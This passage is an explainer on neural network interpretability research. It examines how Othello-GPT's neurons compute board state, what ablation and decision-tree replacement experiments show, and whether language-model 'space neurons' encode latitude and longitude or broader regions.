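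Maar considers this mild evidence against the theory that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but adds that the test covered only one kind of rule and that the code may have had a bug. The threshold is also loose, since a neuron averaging 2.0 when the rule applies and 1.8 when it doesn't would pass. Because GELU's minimum is about −0.17, a difference of 0.17 means the neuron's average activation is positive when the rule applies.

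The test may also have removed too much. L1N421 supplied only 37% of the change at C4, and a third of it came from outside the three leading neurons. If flips are usually spread out like this, keeping only the few best-matched neurons could fail even if each one follows its rule. Singh and colleagues describe Maar's flip circuits as explicitly not rule-based. That description fits the copying by attention better than the flipping neurons, which Maar did define by rules.

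### Many local rules or one algorithm

L1N421 was the main case study behind Lin and colleagues' description of the network as a "bag of heuristics". On this view, the network computes the board by adding up many independent rules, each limited to a small area and right most of the time. They also saw the probe's readings for many squares rise and fall repeatedly through layers 0 to 4, as expected if imperfect rules were partly cancelling each other out. Their caveat about a more compact algorithm applies here too. They worried that Othello-GPT is much too large for its task, which would let it memorise rules that a smaller network wouldn't have room for.

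One reply to their post explains why a transformer can't use the most obvious succinct algorithm, updating the previous board after each move. Suppose the network finishes each board at layer 5. The finished board for move 20 can then affect move 21 only from layer 6 onwards, but the board for move 21 also has to be finished by layer 5. A separate component for working out flips would have the same problem, since it would need its own earlier results as input. The network therefore has to use partly computed boards, which in Othello-GPT seems to mean boards that are probably right. The reply also considers finishing one region of the board before the next, but this would waste capacity whenever play was confined to part of the board.

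The argument rules out replaying the game move by move through finished boards, but it doesn't rule out every compact procedure. For example, each layer could copy colours from the previous layer's rough boards and then apply the flips from the latest move. The copying heads look like part of such a procedure. Maar found that the board read from each layer is very accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse. Repeated correction could produce this pattern if each layer moved that point later, but so could rules of thumb that work best early in the game, when there have been few flips.

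The network's mistakes also don't show which kind of computation it uses, since either kind could become less accurate as flips accumulate. Lin and colleagues suggest that its rare illegal moves could be cases that its rules don't handle. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves increases over the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The probe's board readings also become less accurate late in the game.

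A probe could read the board under either account because it measures only a total. One precise circuit that contributes +2.4 towards "C4 is mine" gives the same reading as thirty crude rules that add up to +2.4. Later neurons also take weighted sums of the stream, so L5N1393 would respond the same way in either case. Training rewards a correct total, however the network computes it. Editing the board with a probe direction also changes the total, so a successful edit shows that later layers use the board but not how earlier layers computed it.

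Cao and colleagues argue that a network can make almost only legal moves, and its board state can be read almost perfectly from its activations, even though it probably relies on memorised statistics of move sequences. They cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a network trained on championship games, which treated a move as legal after one opening but illegal after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games didn't have this problem, so the result is weaker evidence about the Othello-GPT in most of these studies, which was also trained on random games.

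Comparing shifted positions would be more informative. Lin and colleagues report that L1N421's rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, but that is true of any single neuron's rule. If the network had a general procedure for flips, other neurons should apply the same rule below A3 and A5, with the same gate and mistakes. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* covers only the column below A4, and its author left the wider claim for future work.

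## Removing and replacing Othello neurons

A neuron can detect a board pattern almost perfectly and write towards the matching move, yet have little effect on the network's predictions. Lin and colleagues tested this by ablating their pattern neurons one at a time. For each neuron, they collected games that contained one of its patterns and measured how the ablation changed the probability of every move. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the matching move fell by 1.5% on average, while that of the other squares changed by 0.03%.

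The fifty-to-one contrast follows from arithmetic. Probabilities add up to 100%, so if the target move loses 1.5 percentage points, the other 60 tokens must gain 1.5/60 = 0.025 points each on average, or about 0.03. That average would be the same if the ablation had sharply raised some squares and lowered others, so the useful evidence is the fall at the target. On a board with ten legal moves, each has a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 1.5 points is about a seventh of that. A typical pattern neuron therefore contributes to its move's probability, but most of that probability remains without it.

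### Why layer 7 lowers the scores of legal moves

In layer 7, the last layer, ablating a pattern neuron had the opposite effect, raising the probability of its move by 15% on average. The output weights of these neurons also pointed strongly away from the moves whose patterns they detect. If the 15% is in percentage points, a move that started at 10% would rise to 25%. Its odds would go from 1:9 to 1:3, so the neuron had been lowering its score by ln 3, or about 1.1.

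Lin and colleagues suggest that the training target explains why the network detects that a move is legal and then makes it less likely. The best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so scoring a move too high is also a mistake.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose three moves are legal, two of them along one line each and the third along three lines. If the pattern neurons for each line add 2 to the move's score, the scores are 2, 2 and 6. The third move then gets a probability of 0.965 and the others 0.018 each. Since each move is equally likely to come next, the average training loss is

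−⅓ (ln 0.018 + ln 0.018 + ln 0.965) ≈ 2.7

compared with ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for equal probabilities. A late neuron that recognises the third move as legal and subtracts 4 from its score would remove the excess. If this is the right explanation, layer-7 neurons should subtract more from moves that are legal along several lines than from moves that are legal along one. The average of 15% combines both cases, so it can't confirm this.

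Language models show similar behaviour, even though ordinary text rarely has a set of exactly equally likely continuations. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely next token. Late layers may therefore have a more general tendency to lower high scores, with Othello as an especially clear case.

Layer 7 also lowers the scores of illegal moves, such as C0 in Nanda's patching example.

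### Two lines to the same square

Singh and colleagues removed neurons in groups and used a control that comes closer to testing what the neurons are selective for. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column, either of which makes a move there legal. They used one as the intervention pattern and the other as the control. They then used their decision trees to list the neurons that should respond to the intervention pattern.

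They set all of these neurons to zero in two groups of positions from 500 test games. The intervention group had the intervention pattern but not the control pattern, and the control group had the reverse. Both groups had the same target square and ablated neurons, and differed only in the line that made the move legal. If the neurons detect the line in the intervention pattern, the move should lose more probability in the intervention group.

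The comparison could still be unfair if one pattern were easier for the network than the other. Othello games spread outwards from the centre, so patterns near the centre can occur earlier and more often. Singh and colleagues therefore paired patterns that were equally far from the four centre squares, measured in rows plus columns. They also chose at random whether the diagonal or the straight pattern would be the intervention, because a general weakness on diagonals could otherwise have looked like the effect of removing diagonal neurons.

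The table shows their averages, together with the ratio of intervention to control. The outer squares are the 48 outside the central 4×4 block.

| Measure | All 60: intervention | All 60: control | Ratio | Outer 48: intervention | Outer 48: control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the move's score | 1.612 | 0.723 | 2.2 | 1.854 | 0.682 | 2.7 |
| Fall in its probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 1.8 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
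| Share falling below 10% of original probability | 0.287 | 0.094 | 3.1 | 0.344 | 0.079 | 4.4 |
| Share falling below 5% | 0.191 | 0.062 | 3.1 | 0.239 | 0.040 | 6.0 |
| Share falling below 1% | 0.058 | 0.015 | 3.9 | 0.077 | 0.0076 | 10.1 |

The effect goes in the expected direction on every measure, but its size depends heavily on the measure. Singh and colleagues' abstract reports about a five- to tenfold contrast, which matches only the results for the outer squares at the stricter thresholds. The average fall in probability differs by a factor of two at most.

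Strict thresholds give larger ratios because they count only extreme cases. For a move's probability to fall from 10% to 0.1%, its score must drop by about 4.7, far more than the average drop in either group. With a threshold that strict, a moderate difference between the two averages can produce a large ratio between the shares of cases that pass it. On the outer squares, the tenfold ratio is between 7.7% of cases and 0.76%.

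Singh and colleagues left out the twelve squares next to the centre after seeing poor results there, which they attribute to more shared behaviour among those squares. The results for all 60 squares are therefore the safer summary. If every square counts equally in both averages, the score on these twelve fell by about 0.64 in the intervention group and 0.89 in the control group, so the difference between the groups seems to reverse near the centre. This estimate is rough because the same arithmetic gives an impossible, slightly negative share for the 1% threshold.

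The control group's losses are unsurprising, because a neuron that detects "C0 is legal along the diagonal or the row" would be on the list for either pattern, and removing it hurts the prediction of C0 in both groups. The control figure therefore partly measures how many neurons the two lines share.

### Why accuracy hardly changes

The network's accuracy fell only from 99.996% to 99.4% in the intervention group and to 99.7% in the control group. Singh and colleagues count a prediction as accurate if the network's top K moves are all legal, where K is the number of legal moves. An ablation therefore causes an error only if it pushes a legal move below an illegal one, and the gap between them is large.

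In one example, the ablation lowered D1's score from 8.56 to 4.05, while the illegal moves stayed near 2.19. The prediction still counted as accurate. If there were eight legal moves with equal scores before the ablation, D1's probability would have dropped from 12.5% to about 0.16%. In another example, D1 fell to 2.60, just above the illegal moves at 2.26, and the prediction also counted as accurate. The ablation caused an error only when D1's score fell to 1.61, below some of the illegal moves.

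So an unchanged accuracy says little about whether the network uses a neuron. A better measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

It is zero if the probabilities don't change. For the eight-move example, where D1 falls to 0.16% and the other seven share the difference, it is about 0.43, even though the accuracy is still perfect.

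### Decision trees in place of neurons

Ablation can show that the network uses a neuron, but the network might be using some part of the neuron's activation that the proposed rule doesn't describe. To test the rules themselves, Singh and colleagues took the neurons whose decision trees had an R² above 0.7 and replaced each neuron's activation with its tree's prediction. They did this in the first N layers or the last N layers, for different values of N. They excluded layer 7 because it seems to clean up the final output and simple rules don't describe it well.

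With the trees in place, accuracy stayed high and the KL divergence stayed low. Removing the same neurons or fixing them at their mean activations instead made performance drop sharply, especially for layers 5 and 6. This comparison is necessary because more than half the neurons in layer 5 kept their real activations, which might have been enough on their own. The drop shows that they weren't, so the trees must supply most of what the network needs from the neurons they replace.

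The result also suggests that much of the finer variation in these neurons is unnecessary for predicting moves. Each tree outputs at most 16 different values and can miss up to 30% of a neuron's variance. If the missing variance were important, replacing the neurons with trees should have hurt the model's predictions more.

The trees had an advantage over the neurons because they took the true state of the board as input. A neuron depends on the representation of the board in the residual stream, which may be incomplete or wrong. A tree in layer 1 can respond correctly to the owner of C4 even if the network has not yet computed it. The test therefore supports the rules as descriptions of what the neurons output, but it doesn't show that the network could compute those outputs from its own board representation. Singh and colleagues also fitted trees to the linear probes' readings, which would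 test this better, but they didn't use those trees in their interventions.

### How much an ablation removes

Setting a neuron to zero is not always the same as removing its information about the board. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place any ablation on a scale by comparing a neuron's activation on two matched inputs that differ in the feature of interest. If m is the midpoint of the two activations, Δ is the second activation minus the first, and v is the value that the researcher sets on the first input, then the dose is

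λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, −1 replaces it with the activation from the other input, and 0 sets it halfway between the two. Doses below −1 move it past the other input's activation. The experiments were on language models, but the formula applies to any neuron.

A hypothetical Othello neuron has an activation of 1.6 when its pattern is present and 0 when it is absent. Setting the activation to zero gives λ = −1, the value for an absent pattern. If the pattern occurs on 2% of boards, the neuron's mean activation is 0.032, and mean ablation gives λ = −0.96, which is almost the same intervention.

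Now suppose the neuron's activation is 1.6 with the pattern and 1.0 without it. Zero ablation gives λ = −4.3 and puts the activation far outside the neuron's normal range. The mean is 1.012, so mean ablation still gives −0.96. Lin and colleagues found neurons in Othello-GPT that are active on every move, and setting such neurons to zero could disrupt the network in ways unrelated to any pattern. In the layer-wide test, the damage from mean ablation is therefore stronger evidence than the damage from zero ablation. The comparison of two lines used only zero ablation, but both groups received it, so any such disruption should appear in the control too.

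### Why moves keep some of their probability

Setting a whole group of neurons to zero still left the target move with more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the intervention cases on the outer squares. In one example, the probability of H3 fell to between those of the legal and illegal moves. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network must have other ways of predicting these moves that they haven't found.

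The simplest explanation is that other neurons support the same move. The trees miss neurons whose rules are too long, and these stay active after the ablation. The position filter also excluded only the control pattern, so a third line could still make the move legal and activate its own neurons. If so, the move's score should fall by exactly what the ablated neurons had been adding to it, directly or through later neurons they drive. Removing the neurons the trees missed should lower the score further. The effects should be largest on boards with only one line to the square.

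Dropout could have encouraged this kind of redundancy. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout on the attention and on what each layer adds to the residual stream. In GPT-style models, this second kind of dropout sets randomly chosen entries of a layer's output vector to zero. Two neurons in the same layer would lose the same entries, so a copy in another layer is better protection. If dropout is the cause, related neurons should be spread over several layers, and removing the same number of neurons should do more damage to a network trained without dropout.

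Zhang's 6×6 network has some kind of spare capacity, although the evidence comes from features of sparse transcoders rather than neurons. Keeping 205 of the 820 features in use in layer 1 was enough to hold accuracy at 99.5%, as was keeping 265 of 896 in layer 4. But Zhang removed the least active features first, so many of them may have been rarely active rather than redundant, and accuracy is an insensitive measure here too.

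Zhang also zeroed nine layer-4 features that represented an opponent's disc on one square. The model's probability for a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same kind of edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that other features in those layers carried the same information, or that later layers restored it. Zhang tested only one position in one game, and the results don't show which explanation is correct.

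Later layers can respond to an ablation in language models, even when the models had no dropout in training, as McGrath and colleagues found. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this response for individual attention heads as

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after the replacement.

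Part of this repair, possibly 30%, came from the rescaling that the model applies before its final linear map. Removing a component often makes the stream's vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. This would do little for an Othello move. Suppose two legal moves each score 8.6, an ablation takes 2.0 from one, and rescaling then enlarges both scores by 2%, to 6.73 and 8.77. The ablated move recovers 0.13, but the gap grows from 2.0 to 2.04, so the ablated move's probability relative to the other move is slightly lower than without rescaling.

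Rushing and Nanda also found late neurons that cancel the output of earlier components, so there is less to cancel when that output disappears. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair in general works this way, through opposition that is already present before the ablation. In four language models, they gradually changed the neurons that carry most of a true/false judgement and measured the effect of 81 later neurons and other directions. For 68 of these, the effect changed reliably and roughly linearly with the size of the change, whereas the effect of a backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat until some point and then rise. Of the 68, 52 opposed the earlier signal and 16 reinforced it.

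The layer-7 neurons that lower the scores of legal moves could produce the same effect in Othello. Suppose three layer-5 neurons each add 2 to a move's score and layer 7 subtracts half of the total, leaving a score of 3. If a researcher removes one of the three, the other two add 4 and layer 7 subtracts 2, leaving a score of 2. The score falls by 1 instead of the 2 that the removed neuron added, although no backup neuron has become active.

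Holding the layer-7 neurons at their original activations during the ablation would test whether they compensate for the missing layer-5 neuron. If they do, the score in the example would fall by the full 2. If the move survives only because other layer-5 neurons support it, holding layer 7 fixed should make no difference. Reducing the layer-5 neuron in steps could then distinguish constant opposition from a backup that switches on. In Nanda's C0 example, layer 7 reinforced the change instead of compensating in either way, pushing C0 down less once Nanda restored L5N1393.

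## Neurons in language models that respond to latitude and longitude

Gurnee and Tegmark also ablated single neurons to test whether Llama-2 uses the latitude and longitude directions that their probes had found. The rules of Othello determine which move a pattern neuron should affect, but ordinary text has no such rule. They therefore selected "space neurons", whose weights point along the probe's directions, and looked at which predictions got worse without them. These results are from 2023 and apply to Llama-2, which is now several generations old.

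In the introduction to an earlier version of the paper, Gurnee and Tegmark already called these neurons strong evidence that the model truly uses the features, but they didn't mention any interventions there. The evidence for space neurons is mostly correlational, so it matters exactly which quantities the paper correlated.

### Matching weights to a probe

The search compared neuron weights with probe directions, as in the analysis of which squares L5N1393 reads, but it used the latitude and longitude probes and checked both input and output weights. The smallest Llama-2 has 352,256 neurons (32 layers of 11,008) and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the best match among all these neurons would only reach about 0.07 by chance.

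Gurnee and Tegmark then projected the activations recorded for each place name onto the weights of the best-matching neurons. The results followed the true coordinates closely. They calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two sets of values, separately for each type of place. The same neurons were sensitive to location for every type, so a neuron that roughly orders cities from south to north does the same for lakes and buildings. This agrees with the probes' ability to transfer from one type of place to another.

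But a projection onto a neuron's weights is not the neuron's activation. The difference is larger in Llama-2 than in Othello-GPT because each Llama-2 neuron has two vectors of input weights, g and u. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x′) × (u · x′)

where SiLU is a smooth curve much like GELU. The first factor acts as a gate on the second. Imagine a neuron for which u · x′ runs from −2 in the far west to +2 in the far east, while g · x′ depends only on whether the text is about the weather.

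| Text | g · x′ | Activation, far west | Activation, far east |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the weather | 2 | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| About anything else | −4 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

A plot of u · x′ against longitude would look the same in both cases, although the neuron is practically off in the second.

The plot gives even less information about the neuron when it uses output weights. If v is the vector that the neuron writes, v · x measures how much of that direction the residual stream contains, whichever components put it there. The neuron could be inactive on every place name in the dataset and the plot would look the same.

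The way Gurnee and Tegmark chose the neurons also guarantees some correlation. Any vector that resembles a probe will correlate somewhat with what the probe predicts, whether or not the vector belongs to a neuron. If the residual stream varied equally in all directions, a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to a perfect latitude probe would have a correlation of 0.3 with latitude. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the correlation can be far higher than the cosine.

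### What the model loses without them

For the ablations, Gurnee and Tegmark ran the 7-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, including ones about places. They fixed one neuron at zero, measured how much the loss rose for each next token, and listed the ten contexts with the largest increases.

For neuron 7573 in layer 20 (L20.7573), all ten contexts are about climate. In seven of them, the next token is a code from the Köppen climate classification, either "Aw" (tropical savanna) or "Am" (tropical monsoon). The other three continue with a month or a temperature. The largest increase was 2.1, so the probability of the correct code fell to about an eighth of its original value.

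All ten contexts for L20.7423 have some connection with Europe. The next token is "Europe" in five of them, as in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. In two more, it is "Western" or "Southern", presumably followed by "Europe". The increases range from 1.1 to 2.0.

These lists are good evidence that the two neurons affect predictions about geography, but weaker evidence that they carry coordinates. Six of the seven contexts that end in a climate code already contain the word "tropical", so L20.7573 may help to turn a description of a climate into its code, which doesn't require a latitude. One of the "Europe" contexts is about Tenerife, which belongs to Spain but lies off the coast of Morocco. That prediction fits a neuron for "European" better than a neuron for longitude, though one sentence isn't enough to decide between them.

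The ten worst contexts are also an extreme sample, because ablating any neuron will greatly increase the loss somewhere in a large collection of text. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report the average effect of either ablation, on geographic text or on other text, and they don't compare the results with ablations of random neurons. If the average loss on sentences about Europe barely changed, L20.7423 would contribute little outside a few unusual sentences. If ablating random neurons from layer 20 also gave lists about a single topic, the lists would be less striking. Gurnee and Tegmark tested a time neuron more fully. Pinning it to a range of values changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book, and they used nine other neurons from the same layer as a baseline.

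Later work on related neurons includes a random baseline. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), ablating the neurons associated with a culture made the models worse at predicting text from that culture, while ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar difference for 25 cultural groups in models that take images as well as text. These experiments removed groups of neurons, so they don't show what any single neuron contributes. But they suggest that language models have neurons for something close to a region of the world, which is the main alternative to the idea that they have neurons for latitude and longitude.

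### Upper and lower bounds

Gurnee and Tegmark's main argument for the importance of space neurons is that a single neuron gives a lower bound on how well the model represents location. Gurnee and Tegmark treat a supervised probe as an approximate upper bound, because its training picks the best direction for the task. A neuron's weights come only from next-token prediction, and they expect most features to be in superposition, which would make single neurons poor predictors. If one neuron still predicts location fairly well, they conclude that the model has learned the feature and uses it.

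The inequality is sound. Any neuron's weight vector is a possible linear probe, so on the data used for fitting, its projection can't predict latitude better than the best linear probe. But this is equally true of a vector that has no role in the network. The two bounds apply to how well a linear readout can predict location, not to whether the model represents location as a coordinate. A model that stored only country membership could give both a probe and a single neuron high scores, and then even the lower bound would overstate how well the model represents coordinates.

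Finding the neuron also involved some supervision. Its weights came from training on text, but Gurnee and Tegmark picked it out of hundreds of thousands of neurons using a probe trained on coordinate labels.

The argument is stronger as evidence that the model uses the latitude direction. Researchers add a probe to study the network, but a neuron's input weights are part of the network itself. If those weights point along the latitude direction, then something in the model takes that direction as input. It is still unclear what the direction means.

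### A yes-or-no neuron that correlates with longitude

In *Muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the correlations but objected that something can correlate with space without representing it.

Suppose that 40% of the places in a dataset are in the Americas, with an average longitude of −90°, and the other 60% have an average of +30°. Within each group, longitude has a standard deviation of 30°. A region neuron outputs 1 for every place in the Americas and 0 for every other place. The variance of longitude has two parts:

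between the groups: 0.4 × 0.6 × 120² = 3,456

within the groups: 30² = 900

The neuron accounts for all of the first part and none of the second, so

R² = 3,456 / 4,356 ≈ 0.79

and the correlation is √0.79 ≈ 0.89 in size (its sign is negative, because the neuron is on in the west). The Spearman correlation, which Gurnee and Tegmark used, would be about 0.84 if longitudes in each group follow a bell curve. On a scatter plot, this neuron would be easy to recognise, because its values form two flat bands. With some noise, and a few intermediate values for places such as Iceland, the bands would start to look like a slope.

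A few more yes-or-no neurons would come close to a full map. Suppose one neuron marks the eastern half of the places in the Americas and another marks the eastern half of the rest. For a bell curve, splitting a group at its middle accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance within it. The three neurons together reach

R² = (3,456 + 0.64 × 900) / 4,356 ≈ 0.92

which is about the score of the best linear probe on Llama-2's world map. The numbers are invented, but they show that a neuron's correlation can't rule out a code made of regions any more than a probe's score can.

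The two kinds of neuron differ within a region. A neuron that outputs longitude plus random noise has the same overall correlation as the region neuron, 0.89, if the noise has a standard deviation of 34°.

| Neuron | All places | Within the Americas | Within the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for the Americas | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Longitude plus noise | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The most useful single control would be to calculate the correlation with latitude or longitude within each country or continent. A neuron that encodes regions smaller than a continent would still show a correlation within continents but not within its own regions, so a researcher would have to repeat the test at several scales. It would also help to measure activations along a line that crosses a border, because a region neuron's activation should jump at the border, while a coordinate neuron's should change steadily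 on both sides.

Some of a neuron's correlation with latitude or longitude could come from the place names in the dataset. About a quarter of the samples in the world dataset had a state or province attached. Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe wouldn't read its input at the name of the state. But attention heads can still copy "Iowa" forward, which gives the model the region directly. They also note that their data come from English Wikipedia, lean towards the English-speaking world, and include far more railway stations from Britain than from any other country. A neuron for British railway stations would correlate somewhat with latitude for this reason alone.

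A similar problem affects latitude. Most named places are north of the equator, so tropical places have relatively low latitudes in almost any list. A neuron that responds to tropical climates would therefore have a clear negative correlation with latitude, which fits the ablation results for L20.7573. To distinguish it from a latitude neuron, one could compare its responses to the tropics and to places far to the south, such as Tasmania or Patagonia. A latitude neuron should respond even more strongly to the far south than to the tropics, while a tropics neuron shouldn't respond to the far south at all.

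Researchers could also test whether L20.7423 encodes longitude or a region by raising its activation in steps, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with the time neuron. The model's predictions should move from one continent to the next if the neuron encodes longitude, whereas a region neuron should only make "Europe" more or less likely.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses something between regions and coordinates, a "hierarchical mesh" that represents each place as a weighted mix of nearby reference points at several levels of detail. Lyon, for example, might be represented as part "Paris area" and part "northern Italy". Single neurons would then respond to patches of the map, with responses that fade gradually toward the edges, and latitude and longitude would exist only as sums over many neurons.

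### The best of 350,000 neurons

The largest correlation in a search over 350,000 neurons will be higher than a typical one even if none of them has anything to do with location. How much higher depends on how many independent places the dataset contains. With 40,000 independent places, the correlation between a random neuron and longitude has a standard deviation of

1/√40,000 = 0.005

and the best of 350,000 random neurons would reach only 0.02 or so. On this count, chance is no threat at all.

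But the places aren't independent. Towns in one country share a language, a history and a vocabulary, and a neuron that responds to any of these will have similar values for all of them. In the extreme case, each neuron has one value per region, and the dataset amounts to about 30 independent regions. The standard deviation is then close to 0.19, and the best of 350,000 random neurons would have a correlation of about 0.7 with longitude. Adding more towns from the same regions wouldn't lower that figure. The truth is probably between the two cases, and Gurnee and Tegmark's selection by cosine isn't quite the same as selection by correlation, but the best correlation expected by chance depends heavily on how independent the places are.

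A common way to correct for testing many neurons is to use a stricter significance threshold. *From Text to Space* (2025) describes a search in Llama-3.1-8B for units that respond to one square of a 5×5 grid while an agent moves around the grid in a text prompt. Each unit had 25 tests, one per square, and a Bonferroni correction made the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests. Some units passed. This correction wouldn't help with places that aren't independent, because each test would already overstate its significance.

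It would be better to choose the neurons on one set of regions and score them on another. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for single neurons selective for a concept, such as Paris or Einstein. They measured selectivity as the distance between a neuron's average responses with and without the concept. In one representative model, this distance was about 6 standard deviations on the data used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the chosen neuron did worse on new data than neurons chosen for made-up concepts.

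False coordinates would be an especially good control for geography. A researcher could rotate the globe at random, read off a new "latitude" for every place, and repeat the whole search. The false latitudes are just as smooth and just as tied to regions as the real ones. If the best neuron for real latitude is no better than the best neurons for false latitudes, the search has found neurons that vary from region to region, but none with a special connection to latitude.

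Wu and colleagues also found that the kinds of neurons a search finds depend on the response shapes it allows. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with a number in the prompt, the top neurons' activations all rose or fell steadily with the number. When they also allowed curves, they found neurons in every model whose activations peaked at an intermediate number. Searching along a latitude probe is also linear, so it would tend to miss a neuron whose activation peaks at Mediterranean latitudes and falls off to the north and south. The neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark found may therefore look more like coordinates than the model's geographic neurons generally do.

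### Region neurons in an image-text model

Two years earlier, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported region neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. These neurons are in the last layer of CLIP's image side, and each responds to a part of the world in almost any form. One neuron may respond to a picture of a country's name, to local buildings, clothing and wildlife, and to photographs of the country's public figures. It also responds to the matching part of an unlabeled world map. Gurnee and Tegmark mention these neurons as similar to the ones they found.

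The regions range in size from the Northern Hemisphere to the US West Coast. Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the neurons in the layer are regional, or up to 8% with a looser definition. For 64 neurons, the five words with the strongest responses were all geographic. Different versions of CLIP have neurons for different regions. Every version they examined has one for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom, which then seems to fall under a neuron for Europe.

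Neurons for large regions don't always respond to places within them. The Europe neuron responds to the names of European cities, but the United States neuron usually doesn't respond to American cities, which instead activate neurons for smaller regions such as the West Coast. A neuron like the United States one would fit longitude poorly even within its own country, because it switches off towards the Pacific.

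Many other CLIP neurons respond to a region only secondarily. One that responds to entrepreneurship also responds weakly to California, and one for cold responds to the Arctic. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* recommends testing whether a neuron responds to the same region on several maps, and to the names of countries or cities there. A text-only model can't be tested with maps, but the same distinction applies to L20.7573, which could respond mainly to climate and only secondarily to location.

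A neuron's strongest activations can also come from different kinds of input than its moderate ones. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images by hand for one of CLIP's African neurons, which responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Flags, country names and similar signs produced the highest activations. At medium activations, which are much more common, the images mostly showed people of African descent. A list of the top ten examples would not have shown this, and Gurnee and Tegmark's ablation lists each have only ten entries.

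CLIP also has geographic knowledge that doesn't belong to any one neuron. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that the model can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. The city didn't break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They suspected that the information lies along a direction in the activations or in some more complicated shape. So the same layer can contain both neurons for broad regions and a distributed map that supplies the detail.

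### Do nearby places have similar activations?

A search that doesn't assume latitude and longitude at all can ask whether a unit has similar values for neighbouring places. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, did this for Mistral-7B, using about 20,000 place names from Britain and Northern Ireland, Italy, and four US states around New York. Their measure was Moran's I, a standard statistic in geography:

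I = (N/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (aᵢ − ā)(aⱼ − ā) / Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²

Here aᵢ is the unit's value for place i, ā is its average over all N places, wᵢⱼ is the weight for places i and j (for example, 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise), and W is the sum of the weights. If neighbours tend to have values on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and I approaches 1. If location makes no difference, I is close to 0.

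De Sabbata and colleagues calculated Moran's I for 12,288 units in three layers and found that 1,841 of them, or 15%, had a significant value of at least 0.3. One unit in layer 7 had very low values in northern Italy that rose steadily towards the south. A unit in layer 15 had high values in East Anglia and the East Midlands and low ones in London, Manchester, New York City and Philadelphia, a pattern that a latitude probe would not detect.

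De Sabbata and colleagues call the units behind the 15% figure neurons, but they recorded them after the attention step and before the MLP. The units are therefore entries of the vector that the MLP neurons take as input, so the 15% isn't a count of space neurons. A map that lies along a few directions of the residual stream will show up to some extent in many of its entries. The result is about what one would expect from a distributed map, even in a model with no selective neurons.

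The prompts also account for part of the spatial pattern. Each prompt included the country, province or state, as in "Liverpool, New York", to distinguish places with the same name, and the researchers averaged the activations over all its tokens. Places in New York State therefore share part of their average, which makes neighbours alike whatever the model has learned. De Sabbata and colleagues expected this and looked for patterns on a different scale from the areas in the prompts. The gradient along Italy is the best example, because the names of provinces don't indicate how far south they are. Even so, the model would need only one value for each province to produce that gradient.

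Moran's I can't separate regions from coordinates either. For a yes-or-no unit that is on for a share p of places, when a share s of neighbouring pairs lie across the border, I is roughly

1 − s / (2p(1 − p))

With the same 40% region and 5% of pairs across the border, this gives 0.90. A unit that followed longitude smoothly could hardly score much higher.

Most of the units with a high I seemed to respond to several unrelated areas. The layer 7 unit whose activation rises towards southern Italy also has very high values for New York State and Northern Ireland. Gurnee and Tegmark's plots of the whole world would show a second area like this only if it disturbed the overall trend.

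### Causal tests after Llama-2

Some later experiments changed a model's geographic information directly, although usually not through single neurons. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports that editing the distributed spatial representations of two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, changed which country they predicted for a city. This is evidence that the models use those representations, but a model can name a city's country from its region alone, without its latitude and longitude.

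De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, argue that probes can provide only preliminary evidence. They ran Gemma 2 2B on sentences that placed a British town a stated distance from a city, and replaced some activations with those from a sentence that placed the town "near" the city. The effect was largest in early layers at the number, such as "hundred", and was weaker and more spread out at "miles" and "from". They replaced the output of whole MLPs, five layers at a time, so the experiment can't identify individual neurons.

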